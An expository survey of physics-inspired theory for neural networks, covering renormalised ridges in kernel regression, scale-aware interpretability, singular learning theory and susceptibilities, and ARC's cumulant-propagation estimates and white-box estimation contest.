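Renormalisation of networks has so far worked best for kernel regression, which hardly learns the modes with small eigenvalues. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Jefferson, Maiti, Ringel and Howard (2024) treat the modes that the data cannot determine as the fine detail and remove them.

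Their version of kernel regression has a ridge, a constant σ² added to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix K, so that the prediction becomes

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ridge lets the model miss its training targets slightly, which helps if the targets are noisy. With one training example, a kernel value of 1 and a target of 1, a ridge of 0.25 gives an output of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 at the training input.

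With a large ridge σ² and many examples, the model recovers a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/N) of a mode with eigenvalue λ, where N is the number of examples. This is the earlier learnability formula with κ = σ²/N. This value of κ can be badly wrong when the ridge is small. Suppose there are 100 examples, a ridge of 0.1, two strong modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001 each. Then σ²/N = 0.001, and by the formula the model would recover half of every weak mode. That would amount to learning 500 modes from 100 examples, which is impossible.

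The formula is wrong because it ignores how the weak modes affect the others. Before training, each mode's coefficient is random, with a variance equal to its eigenvalue. At a typical input, the weak modes together contribute a random amount with a variance of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A hundred examples are far too few to determine this contribution, so it affects the strong modes like noise in the targets. We can therefore delete the weak modes from the model if we add their variance to the ridge, raising it from 0.1 to 1.1. Now σ²/N is 0.011, and the model recovers 99% and 98% of the two strong modes. It recovers only 8% of each weak mode, so it was reasonable to treat these as unlearned.

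Jefferson and colleagues carry this out in thin slices, as in the spin chain. In the example, a slice could be ten weak modes, which raise the ridge by 0.01. As long as the variance in a slice is much smaller than the current ridge, its only effect is

new ridge = old ridge + variance removed.

The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, meaning one whose eigenvalue is at least the current ridge divided by N. The eigenvalue takes the place of the spacing between spins, and the amount of data determines the final cutoff.

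The sharp cutoff is an approximation because it treats a mode that is 8% learned as unlearned. Simon and colleagues' formula treats each mode individually and gives κ = 0.0103 in this example instead of 0.011. Both calculations assume that the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables.

### How fast the error falls with more data

Jefferson and colleagues also use the growing ridge to explain power laws in the error of kernel regression. On real data, the eigenvalues often fall roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose the eigenvalue of the k-th mode is 1/k², and the target has the same mixture of modes. With a fixed ridge, the number of learned modes grows as √N and the error falls as 1/√N. With no initial ridge, the unlearned modes beyond the k-th supply a ridge of about 1/k. The k-th mode is then learnable when N is about (1/k) ÷ (1/k²) = k, so N examples are enough to learn about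 N modes, and the error falls as 1/N. A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10 with a fixed ridge and 100 with no initial ridge.

The second rate agrees with an earlier result that other researchers derived from the full equations. Jefferson and colleagues call their own argument heuristic because it uses the large-ridge approximation at the point where that approximation is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

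### A ridge that varies with the input

If the removed modes depend on the ones that remain, a single new ridge isn't enough. Jefferson and colleagues show this with a kernel that has two modes, x and x² − 1, where x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the first mode determines the second. The target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, is uncorrelated with both modes, so the standard theory predicts that the trained model outputs zero on average.

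Removing the second mode, with eigenvalue λ₂, multiplies the squared error at each input by a weight of

1 − (λ₂/σ²)(x² − 1)².

Inputs where the removed mode is large get less weight, because the mode produces the most noise there. This weighting makes the target correlated with x, so the model should learn a small negative slope.

Jefferson and colleagues checked the prediction by running kernel regression on many random datasets of 100 points, with σ² = 400 and λ₂ = 0.1. The average output was almost zero without the second mode, and a slope appeared when it was included. The effect is tiny, with a predicted slope of less than 0.03 for a target that typically has a size of about 11. They chose a case in which the approximation is safe, which also keeps the correction small. The experiment confirms that the standard theory misses something, but it used a regression with two modes and no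 neural network.

### A ridge that nobody added

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, reach similar conclusions using random matrix theory. In their account, randomness in the choice of training examples multiplies the ridge by a factor S of at least 1. For the example with 1,000 weak modes, S is about 10, so the ridge of 0.1 acts like a ridge of 1.03.

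Renormalisation can make the ridge positive even if it starts at zero. For linear regression with F input features of equal variance and N examples, the renormalised ridge per example is F/N − 1 if there are more features than examples, and zero otherwise. The table shows the effect for 1,000 features, a target variance of 1 and a label noise variance of 0.1. The error is the squared distance from the noise-free target on new inputs.

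| Training examples | Renormalised ridge | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

In double descent, more data first makes the model worse, then better. Near 1,000 examples, the model can only just fit its training data, and it needs extreme weights to do so. With far fewer examples than features, many solutions fit, and the renormalised ridge keeps the weights moderate. Atanasov and colleagues think this is why models with more parameters than data can still generalise.

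They also find such peaks without any noise in the labels. One of their models has 10 modes with eigenvalue 1, 100 with 0.01 and 10,000 with 0.00001. When the number of training examples is close to the size of one group, the modes in the weaker groups act as noise and the error can rise.

Atanasov and colleagues simulated regressions with 20 random training sets for each setting. The renormalised ridge, the training error and the test error all matched the theory very well. They also show that the test error, including label noise, is S² times the training error, and that we can estimate S from the training data alone, without knowing the eigenvalues or the true target. If S is 3, for example, the test error should be nine times the training error.

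This comes close to a practical tool, but it applies to regression on fixed features. When a network learns features, its modes change, and a cutoff chosen at the start can remove the wrong ones. In Saxe's linear network, the kernel for the strongest mode started at 0.002, so discarding all modes below 0.01 at the start would have removed the most important pattern in the data. Li and Sompolinsky's kernel renormalisation handles learned layers, but it is exact only without activation functions.

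### Scales in the model and scales in the tool

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose building interpretability tools on renormalisation. They want to borrow from physics the question of which details can safely be ignored at a given level of description, but they do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense.

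They distinguish scales that a model acquires in training from scales that a tool imposes on it. Their clearest example of the first kind is diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Heavy noise leaves only the overall layout visible, while light noise leaves the textures visible too, so the amount of noise orders the details from coarse to fine. Language models probably have several such scales. They track the topic or the speaker over long stretches of text, and grammar over short ones.

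The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder is an example of an imposed scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use them because layers seem to store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, and the dictionary may separate these features. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, features tend to split, so a feature for scientists may be replaced by separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to a physical system in which things look identical at low resolution but different at higher resolution.

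In the spin chain, a formula gives the coarse coupling from the fine one. But researchers usually train a small and a large dictionary separately, and no formula derives the scientist feature from the three that replace it. Greenspan and colleagues also list evidence that autoencoders trained with different data, settings or random seeds find different features. If two dictionaries of the same size disagree, some of the differences between a small and a large one must have causes other than resolution. A good test of the analogy would be to predict a small dictionary's features from those of a large one before training the small one.

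Greenspan and colleagues want a tool's cutoff to match the finest distinctions the network has learned. Otherwise, a larger dictionary could keep splitting features into finer distinctions than the model makes. They suggest looking for sudden drops in the eigenvalues of a kernel or in the variance of activations.

The personal blog Fruit of Preterition has a more specific proposal for finding the cutoff. It starts from the neural tangent kernel of a trained network and builds a random walk that tends to step between inputs, or between weights, with large kernel values. The walker tends to stay within strongly linked groups. Suppose there are four units in two pairs, and at each step the walker lands in its current pair with probability 0.95, on either member equally often. The eigenvalues of the walk are then 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups, so nobody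 has to choose the number by hand. If there is no gap, the network has no natural cutoff of this kind. The post proposes a first experiment but leaves open whether anything in a network corresponds to fixed points or universality.

### Bounding the effect of what is left out

Interpretability tools currently come without guarantees about what they miss. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees that changing the detail that a coarse description of the network leaves out cannot alter a particular behaviour by more than a stated amount. This would be valuable for safety because it would put an upper bound on how much harmful behaviour could come from details that nobody has examined.

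General-purpose bounds are far too weak to show that a discarded part of the activations has little effect on the output. Suppose a tool discards a part of size at most 0.1, and each of the 50 layers that follow can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 1.5. The bound on the change in the output is then 0.1 × 1.5⁵⁰, or about 64 million. Renormalisation would help if someone could prove that the influence of the discarded part shrinks from layer to layer, as the coupling does in the spin chain.

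Variance is also a risky measure of what matters. If a direction in the activations is zero on almost all inputs but has a size of 10 on one input in a million, its variance is about 10² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction. A cutoff based on variance would discard it, yet on that one input it is ten times as large as the ordinary directions and could trigger a harmful output. Physicists call quantities "dangerously irrelevant" if they shrink under renormalisation but still affect large-scale behaviour, and Greenspan and colleagues list them in their agenda among the ways their approach could fail. They also say that a probabilistic bound is more realistic than a strict one, but a probabilistic bound would weaken the guarantee for the rare cases that motivate it.

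### Distance in a network

Bounds of this kind work in physics largely because interactions are local. Each spin in the chain interacts only with its neighbours, even after other spins are removed. Greenspan and colleagues note that removing spins exactly from a two-dimensional grid creates direct interactions between distant spins, and that deleting these interactions makes the predictions inexact. Physicists therefore prefer schemes that keep interactions short-ranged.

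The neurons in a fully connected layer have no positions, and each one affects every neuron in the next layer. Greenspan and colleagues consider several other ways to define distance, including the distance between words in a text or pixels in an image, links in a graph of the data, and similarity according to a kernel. Distance in a text seems a poor choice for transformers, since an attention head can connect words thousands of positions apart, and induction heads depend on this ability. Greenspan and colleagues regard finding the right notion of distance as an open problem, and warn that a bad choice could produce a coarse description as hard to understand as the network.

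Kernel regression doesn't need a notion of distance because its modes are uncorrelated and, by assumption, nearly independent, so removing one affects the others only through the ridge. The example with x and x² − 1 shows that this no longer holds when modes depend on each other. Features in a trained language model surely depend on each other too, since "Einstein" rarely occurs without "scientist".

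Another difficulty, raised by a reader of *Renormalization Redux*, is that networks may be too differentiated to average over. The reader asked whether a physics-style theory, given chemical measurements from randomly ordered points inside a tiger, could get past the animal's overall thermodynamics to its cells and tissues. One author answered with semiconductors. Physicists treat the regular crystal as a smooth background, but they model the few impurity atoms nearest the place of interest individually and average only over the distant ones. Similarly, a theory of a network would explain a behaviour by a few specific circuits and treat everything else as averaged background.

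This would give the averaging theories and mechanistic interpretability separate jobs within one explanation. The proposal also includes a modest first step. When an interpretation does not fully reproduce a model's activations, researchers could describe the remainder as Gaussian noise with the right correlations, as well as reporting its size. Someone would still have to find the circuits, and the approach works only if the rest of the network acts as a background to the behaviour in question.

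### Evidence from trained networks

Most of the exact results concern networks that have not learned features. The layer recursion describes networks with random weights, and the renormalised ridge describes regression with a fixed kernel. Two pieces of evidence involve trained networks more directly.

Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, who used training data to estimate the test error of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel of pretrained networks. The estimate accurately predicted how this error falls as the amount of data grows. As with the trained kernel that Vyas and colleagues used, the calculation does not explain how the features arose. *Renormalization Redux* describes experiments by Berman and colleagues on MNIST, where a renormalised description made much better predictions than the infinite-width theory it was correcting, but expresses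 doubt that this will extend to tasks that need rich feature learning.

Greenspan and colleagues point to *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) as a less idealised theoretical treatment of renormalisation and universality in networks.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme for interpretability. They want to build a toy model of renormalisation by training small networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and then develop a general tool that extracts descriptions of a real model at several scales. They hope to repeat the success of sparse autoencoders, which became a mainstream tool within a year of a toy model of overlapping features. In February 2026 they left both steps to future work. They expected rigorous bounds to hold first in toy models under restricted conditions, and warned that the bounds might weaken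 in realistic settings or that the tool might need too much compute to run on the largest models.

Until there are proofs, a proposed experimental check is to change only the discarded part of a model's activations and measure whether the behaviour of interest stays within the claimed tolerance. If it doesn't, the cutoff, the ordering of features or the choice of scale was wrong. If it does, the result is encouraging but covers only the changes that were tried.

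## How a trained network responds to small changes in its data

Perturbation theory can also start from one trained network, rather than from an infinitely wide network whose solution is then corrected for finite width. We change the network's data slightly and calculate how its parts respond. The small number in this expansion is the size of the change. The response depends on how far the weights can move without raising the loss, so the method needs a description of the loss around the trained weights. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, provides one.

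### Counting the directions that the data fix

Neural networks violate the assumption in classical statistics that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction. In Saxe's linear network, the weights a and b fit a mode of strength 2 whenever ab = 2, so the pairs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) are all equally good. The best weights form a curve along which the loss is constant, and such a loss is called degenerate.

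Watanabe's theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient, λ. Suppose the lowest loss is zero, and consider the volume of weight settings whose loss is below a small threshold ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. With a single weight w, we can work it out directly:

| Loss | Weights with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Weights with loss below 10⁻⁸ | λ |
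|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.0001 to 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 1/4 |

Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times narrower (10,000^(1/2)) and the second 10 times narrower (10,000^(1/4)). The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the data constrain the weight less.

A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, because each direction contributes 1/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0, so on the curve ab = 2 the two weights together have λ = 1/2. In this sense λ is half the effective number of parameters.

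It matters for learning because of the free energy, which measures how strongly the Bayesian approach favours a region of weights. (A lower free energy means a more probable region.) It is minus the logarithm of the integral of e^(−n × loss) over the region, where n is now the number of training examples and not the width. For many examples,

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n.

The second term is correct for both one-weight losses, w² and w⁴. The integral of e^(−nw²) is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant. The integral of e^(−nw⁴) is proportional to n^(−1/4), and minus its logarithm is ¼ log n plus a constant. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ replaces d/2 in the classical complexity penalty.

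The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are 1,092 and 1,361, so the simple solution is preferred. With 100,000, they are 10,115 and 9,576, so the complex one is preferred. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples.

### Estimating λ around one set of weights

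We can't measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, but we can estimate λ by random sampling. We draw many weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−t × loss), where t is a large number. For the losses w² and w⁴, the average of t × loss is exactly λ, which is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. For a trained network, we average how much higher the loss of the sampled weights is than that of the trained weights, and multiply by t.

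For a real network, the sampler starts from the trained weights and takes gradient descent steps with random noise added. An extra force pulls the weights back towards their starting point, so that the samples describe this solution rather than a distant one. The samples are then used to estimate the local learning coefficient. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for example, used t = 30, a pull of strength γ = 200, and four chains of 200 samples each. It also estimated the coefficient for single attention heads by letting only one head's weights vary.

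The pull affects the answer. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that a direction in which the loss is ½μw² contributes

½ × tμ / (tμ + γ)

to the estimate. At the settings above, a steep direction with μ = 100 contributes 0.47, close to the ideal 1/2. One with μ = 6.7 contributes 0.25, and one with μ = 0.1 contributes 0.007, although all three have λ = 1/2. In practice the estimate counts mainly the steep directions, so two estimates are comparable only if they used the same settings.

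### What the estimate follows during training

As a network learns, the data determine more of its weights, and the estimate of λ changes. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used these changes to trace stages of learning in small transformers.

Ji and colleagues tested what such changes mean in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the task of predicting the correct closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They first used interventions alone to identify 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) as the circuit for the task. Then they ranked the components by a measure of the loss's geometry and by the damage from removing each one. In the final model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified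 a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

They also followed the model through 154 snapshots of its training, during which it learned, among other things, how far back the last unclosed bracket was. A linear readout of the activations explained 3% of the variation in this distance at the start and 68% by the end. The sampled estimate of λ had a correlation of 0.46 with this improvement after adjusting for other trends.

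λ says little about how strong a component is. Suppose a network's output is s × θ, where θ is a weight with a trained value of 1, and its loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Then λ is 1/2 whatever s is, but setting θ to 0 costs 0.5 if s = 1 and 4.5 if s = 3. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia. For components outside the circuit, changes in a count of the steep directions had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the damage from removing the component. For components in the circuit, the correlation was 0.09. Their importance grew mainly along directions that the data had already fixed.

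### Why the response is a covariance

λ describes a network under fixed data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked how it changes when the data change. They call the answer a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

For a component such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights move and all the others keep their trained values. The average of φ over the samples, multiplied by t, is the component's local learning coefficient. Replacing a small fraction h of the training distribution with other data, such as computer code, changes the loss of every weight setting from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is its loss on the new data minus its loss on the old.

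The probability of each sampled setting is therefore multiplied by e^(−thΔL), which is about 1 − thΔL when h is small. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the original samples, the new average of φ is

(⟨φ⟩ − th⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − th⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − th × (⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The denominator is there because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing the change by th gives the susceptibility:

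χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

So we can calculate the response to new data from samples drawn under the old data, without retraining. For example, suppose there are two equally likely weight settings, one with φ = 1 and ΔL = 0.2, and the other with φ = 3 and ΔL = −0.2. The covariance is −0.2, so χ = 0.2. If th = 0.1, the predicted average of φ rises from 2 to 2.02, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. The formula holds only for small shifts. If th = 10, it predicts an average of 4, which is impossible because no mixture of 1 and 3 can average more than 3. The exact answer is 2.96.

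Physicists know this result as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins with a wall down the middle and one gap in the wall. They measured the covariance between one spin on the left side and the total magnetisation of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half was larger than with the right, by a factor that reached 25 or more, so one can tell from the covariances alone which side of the wall the spin is on. Near the critical temperature the ratio fell towards 1, because correlations spread through the gap. The method can therefore miss real structure at the wrong temperature. For a network, the experimenter has to choose the corresponding setting, t.

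Baker and colleagues usually make the smallest possible change to the data, giving more weight to a single token (a word or word fragment) in its context. Averaging the responses to these changes gives the response to any other shift in the data. After the component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the component that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the component presumably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the component hinders that prediction.

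If φ is instead the loss on a test example, the same covariance estimates how a training example influences that prediction, which data attribution with the neural tangent kernel also tries to estimate. The derivation also doesn't refer to neurons or layers. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies it to Turing machines, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies it to networks trained on physical data.

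### Recovering known attention heads

Baker and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. They computed the response of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer.

The strongest pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads, generally positive at the ends of words and negative at their beginnings. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance in those layers, but it separated the heads by function. The five heads of the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences, had the opposite sign from the other eleven. Earlier ablation work had identified these five heads. The separation appeared in all four copies of the network, which were trained from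 different random seeds. A weaker third pattern included three heads that ablations had linked to closing brackets, though the match was less clear.

The susceptibility calculation starts from the weights of one trained network, so unlike a theory of an ensemble of networks, it can locate attention heads in that particular network. But the induction pattern accounted for under 2% of the variance, and the researchers recognised it partly because they already knew which heads to expect.

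Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure that nobody had mapped. They calculated how Pythia-14M's heads respond to 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar responses into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those that mark italics, while variable names such as h, u and y after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. This is moderate support, since the comparison used two different models and a match required only that the feature be unusually active on the cluster's tokens.

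They also offer a reason for the clusters. Like Saxe and colleagues, they split the data into modes, which here are patterns that link contexts to the tokens that follow them. The network's response to a token is a weighted sum of its responses to the modes, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar responses. But nobody can calculate the modes of all text, so the link between a given cluster and a given mode remains a hypothesis.

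The clusters from Pythia-14M also held together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models' own responses, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. One reason they suggest is that sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows.

### Choosing data to change a model

If susceptibilities predict the effect of a change in the data, we can also run the calculation backwards to find the change that would have a desired effect. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* for a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Their model was based on Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion parameters, and estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Ji and colleagues' survey of earlier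 work mentions no larger model, and the largest Pythia model it lists in this line of research has 6.9 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, would change the loss on a benchmark. They then solved for the weights that would raise the loss on questions where style gives away the right answer and lower it where style is misleading, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the misleading questions and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on those where style gives away the answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

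The method had one bad side effect. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy version of questions that a chatbot should answer but might wrongly refuse. Wang and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the method had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 pairs in which a short refusal lost to a much longer answer. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining removed about two-thirds of the damage. The explanation therefore passed a test by intervention, although it concerned training examples and not parts of the network. This experiment was the largest run of the method, but it used the loss on a benchmark as φ, so it did not identify the role of any attention head.

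The weights also raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the misleading questions by 13.6 points, without any new susceptibilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points.

The theory does not fully account for these results. The requested changes in the loss were about as large as the losses themselves, far too large to count as small shifts. Wang and colleagues say the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and they chose its strength by trial and error.

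### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In the case with 43,000 examples, Bayesian learning switches to the complex solution, but gradient descent might reach it much earlier or never.

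One reply is to use the theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model. The shape of the loss around the trained weights is a fact about the network, however it was trained, so λ and the susceptibilities can still be used as measurements. The local approach doesn't justify predictions about training, because retraining on shifted data may lead to a different part of weight space, which samples around the old solution do not cover. The reward model experiment shows that such a prediction can be useful, but it is one case and it needed tuning.

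### What the sampler measures

The samples are only approximate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that the fast sampler is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but reports that it agreed with a slower standard method on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that estimates of susceptibilities from a finite dataset approach the right value as the dataset grows, but their proof does not address errors in the sampler. Timaeus, the research organisation behind much of this work, wrote in a review of its work in 2024 that scaling its techniques to billions of parameters had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, and say that the relationship between their samples and the intended distribution is not well understood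 theoretically.

Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its samples no longer described the trained network. Pulling the weights back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull. They therefore sampled much smaller weight changes that preserved the predictions. In that range, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and a calculation using only its curvature gave the average loss to within 0.04%.

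Singular learning theory's advantage over classical statistics is that it handles losses like w⁴, but this made almost no difference to the estimate in the region where the samples still describe the trained model. The number of steep directions also kept growing as t increased, so there was no definite value of λ to read off. The usual sampler does detect something beyond curvature, since its estimate followed the model's growing ability to track open brackets and no local measure did. But that information comes from weights at which the model's predictions differ from those of the trained model, and the theory of a single solution does not explain it.

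### Reading the results

A rise in λ shows that the data have fixed more of the weights, but neither λ nor a table of susceptibilities shows by itself what the network learned. For both the induction heads and the bracket circuit, researchers found this out by intervening on the network.

Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, write the labels for their 510 clusters, then reviewed them by hand. They judged that in most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. A good label identifies which tokens get similar responses from the heads, but not what the heads compute to produce those responses.

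## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

Susceptibilities show which data a part of a network responds to, but measuring them takes many samples of nearby weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on any input. In 2026, Wu and colleagues did this for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights.

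Wu and colleagues' method uses cumulants, as the expansion in powers of 1/width does, but it averages over inputs instead of initial weights. For example, a network with one weight, w, might have the output ReLU(wx). The average of ReLU over a standard normal variable is 0.399. For the input x = 2, the average output over standard normal weights is 2 × 0.399 = 0.8, which describes the ensemble. A particular network with w = 3 outputs 6 at x = 2, and its average output over standard normal inputs is 3 × 0.399 = 1.2. Wu and colleagues use random weights only to generate test networks.

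### Carrying statistics from layer to layer

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

Cumulant propagation passes a summary of all possible inputs through the network. The summary consists of each neuron's mean, the covariances between neurons and, for more accuracy, third and higher cumulants. The calculation starts with the inputs, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants. The activation function requires an approximation, because its output depends on the whole distribution and the summary keeps only part of it.

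In a small example, two neurons take independent standard Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂ and output ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and ReLU(x₁). Both sums have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Each neuron therefore averages 0.399, and exact formulas for Gaussian sums give the outputs a variance of 0.341 and a covariance of 0.180. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU again. Its sum has mean 0 and variance 2 × (0.341 − 0.180) = 0.322, so its standard deviation is 0.568. If the sum were Gaussian, the neuron would average 0.568 × 0.399 = 0.227, but its true average is 0.178.

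The estimate is too high because the sum is exactly 0 whenever both earlier neurons are off, which happens 35% of the time. The fourth cumulant measures part of this departure from a Gaussian distribution. For a sum with mean 0 and excess kurtosis κ, the first correction multiplies the estimate by 1 − κ/24. Here κ is 2.13, which lowers the estimate to 0.206.

In a wide network with random weights, each sum has hundreds of terms and is much closer to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues show that if the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ. In their experiments with ReLU networks, the error followed this rule closely at large widths.

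Two different neurons typically have a correlation of only about 1/√n, so terms with high powers of it are negligible. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so a naive version of the method that also drops the corresponding terms leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

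The other difficulty is the amount of computation. At width 256, the table of third cumulants has about 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues store it as products of smaller tables, which makes the calculation faster by a factor of about n, the width. They prove that for networks of fixed depth, and a squared error below about 1/n², the method needs n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and does not establish how wide a network has to be before the advantage appears.

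### Results on random networks

For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they usually did 10 to 100 times better. In some cases, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with fewer than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth cumulants.

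Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if the neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They allowed about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times below that limit, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below it.

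Estimating behaviour from weights matters for safety because ordinary training can correct a harmful behaviour only if it occurs in the training samples. The estimate from cumulant propagation is a differentiable function of the weights, so developers could in principle use gradient descent to lower the estimated probability of an event that has never happened. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used the method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is guaranteed only while the weights are random. They credit Fischer, René and colleagues, who in 2022 trained small models on MNIST and similar tasks using only means and covariances.

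The method compares less well with sampling on running time than on operation count. Its code often takes longer to run than sampling, because a small share of the operations accounts for most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this, but the method's weakness at greater depth is more fundamental. They conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width that also controls Roberts and Yaida's expansion. They don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling in very deep or very narrow networks.

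### A public contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a public contest to find better ways to estimate a network's behaviour. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer, within a fixed budget of operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

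The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of contestants' reports, describes several strong entries of this kind, which replaced random inputs with 66,048 fixed points spread evenly over a sphere. Only the direction of an input matters here, because doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. Many entries also skipped neurons that test runs had shown to be inactive. The best published cumulant method had about eight times the squared error of the evenly spread points on the same networks. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors too low for any published technique to explain, and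 the organisers removed them in the final rescoring.

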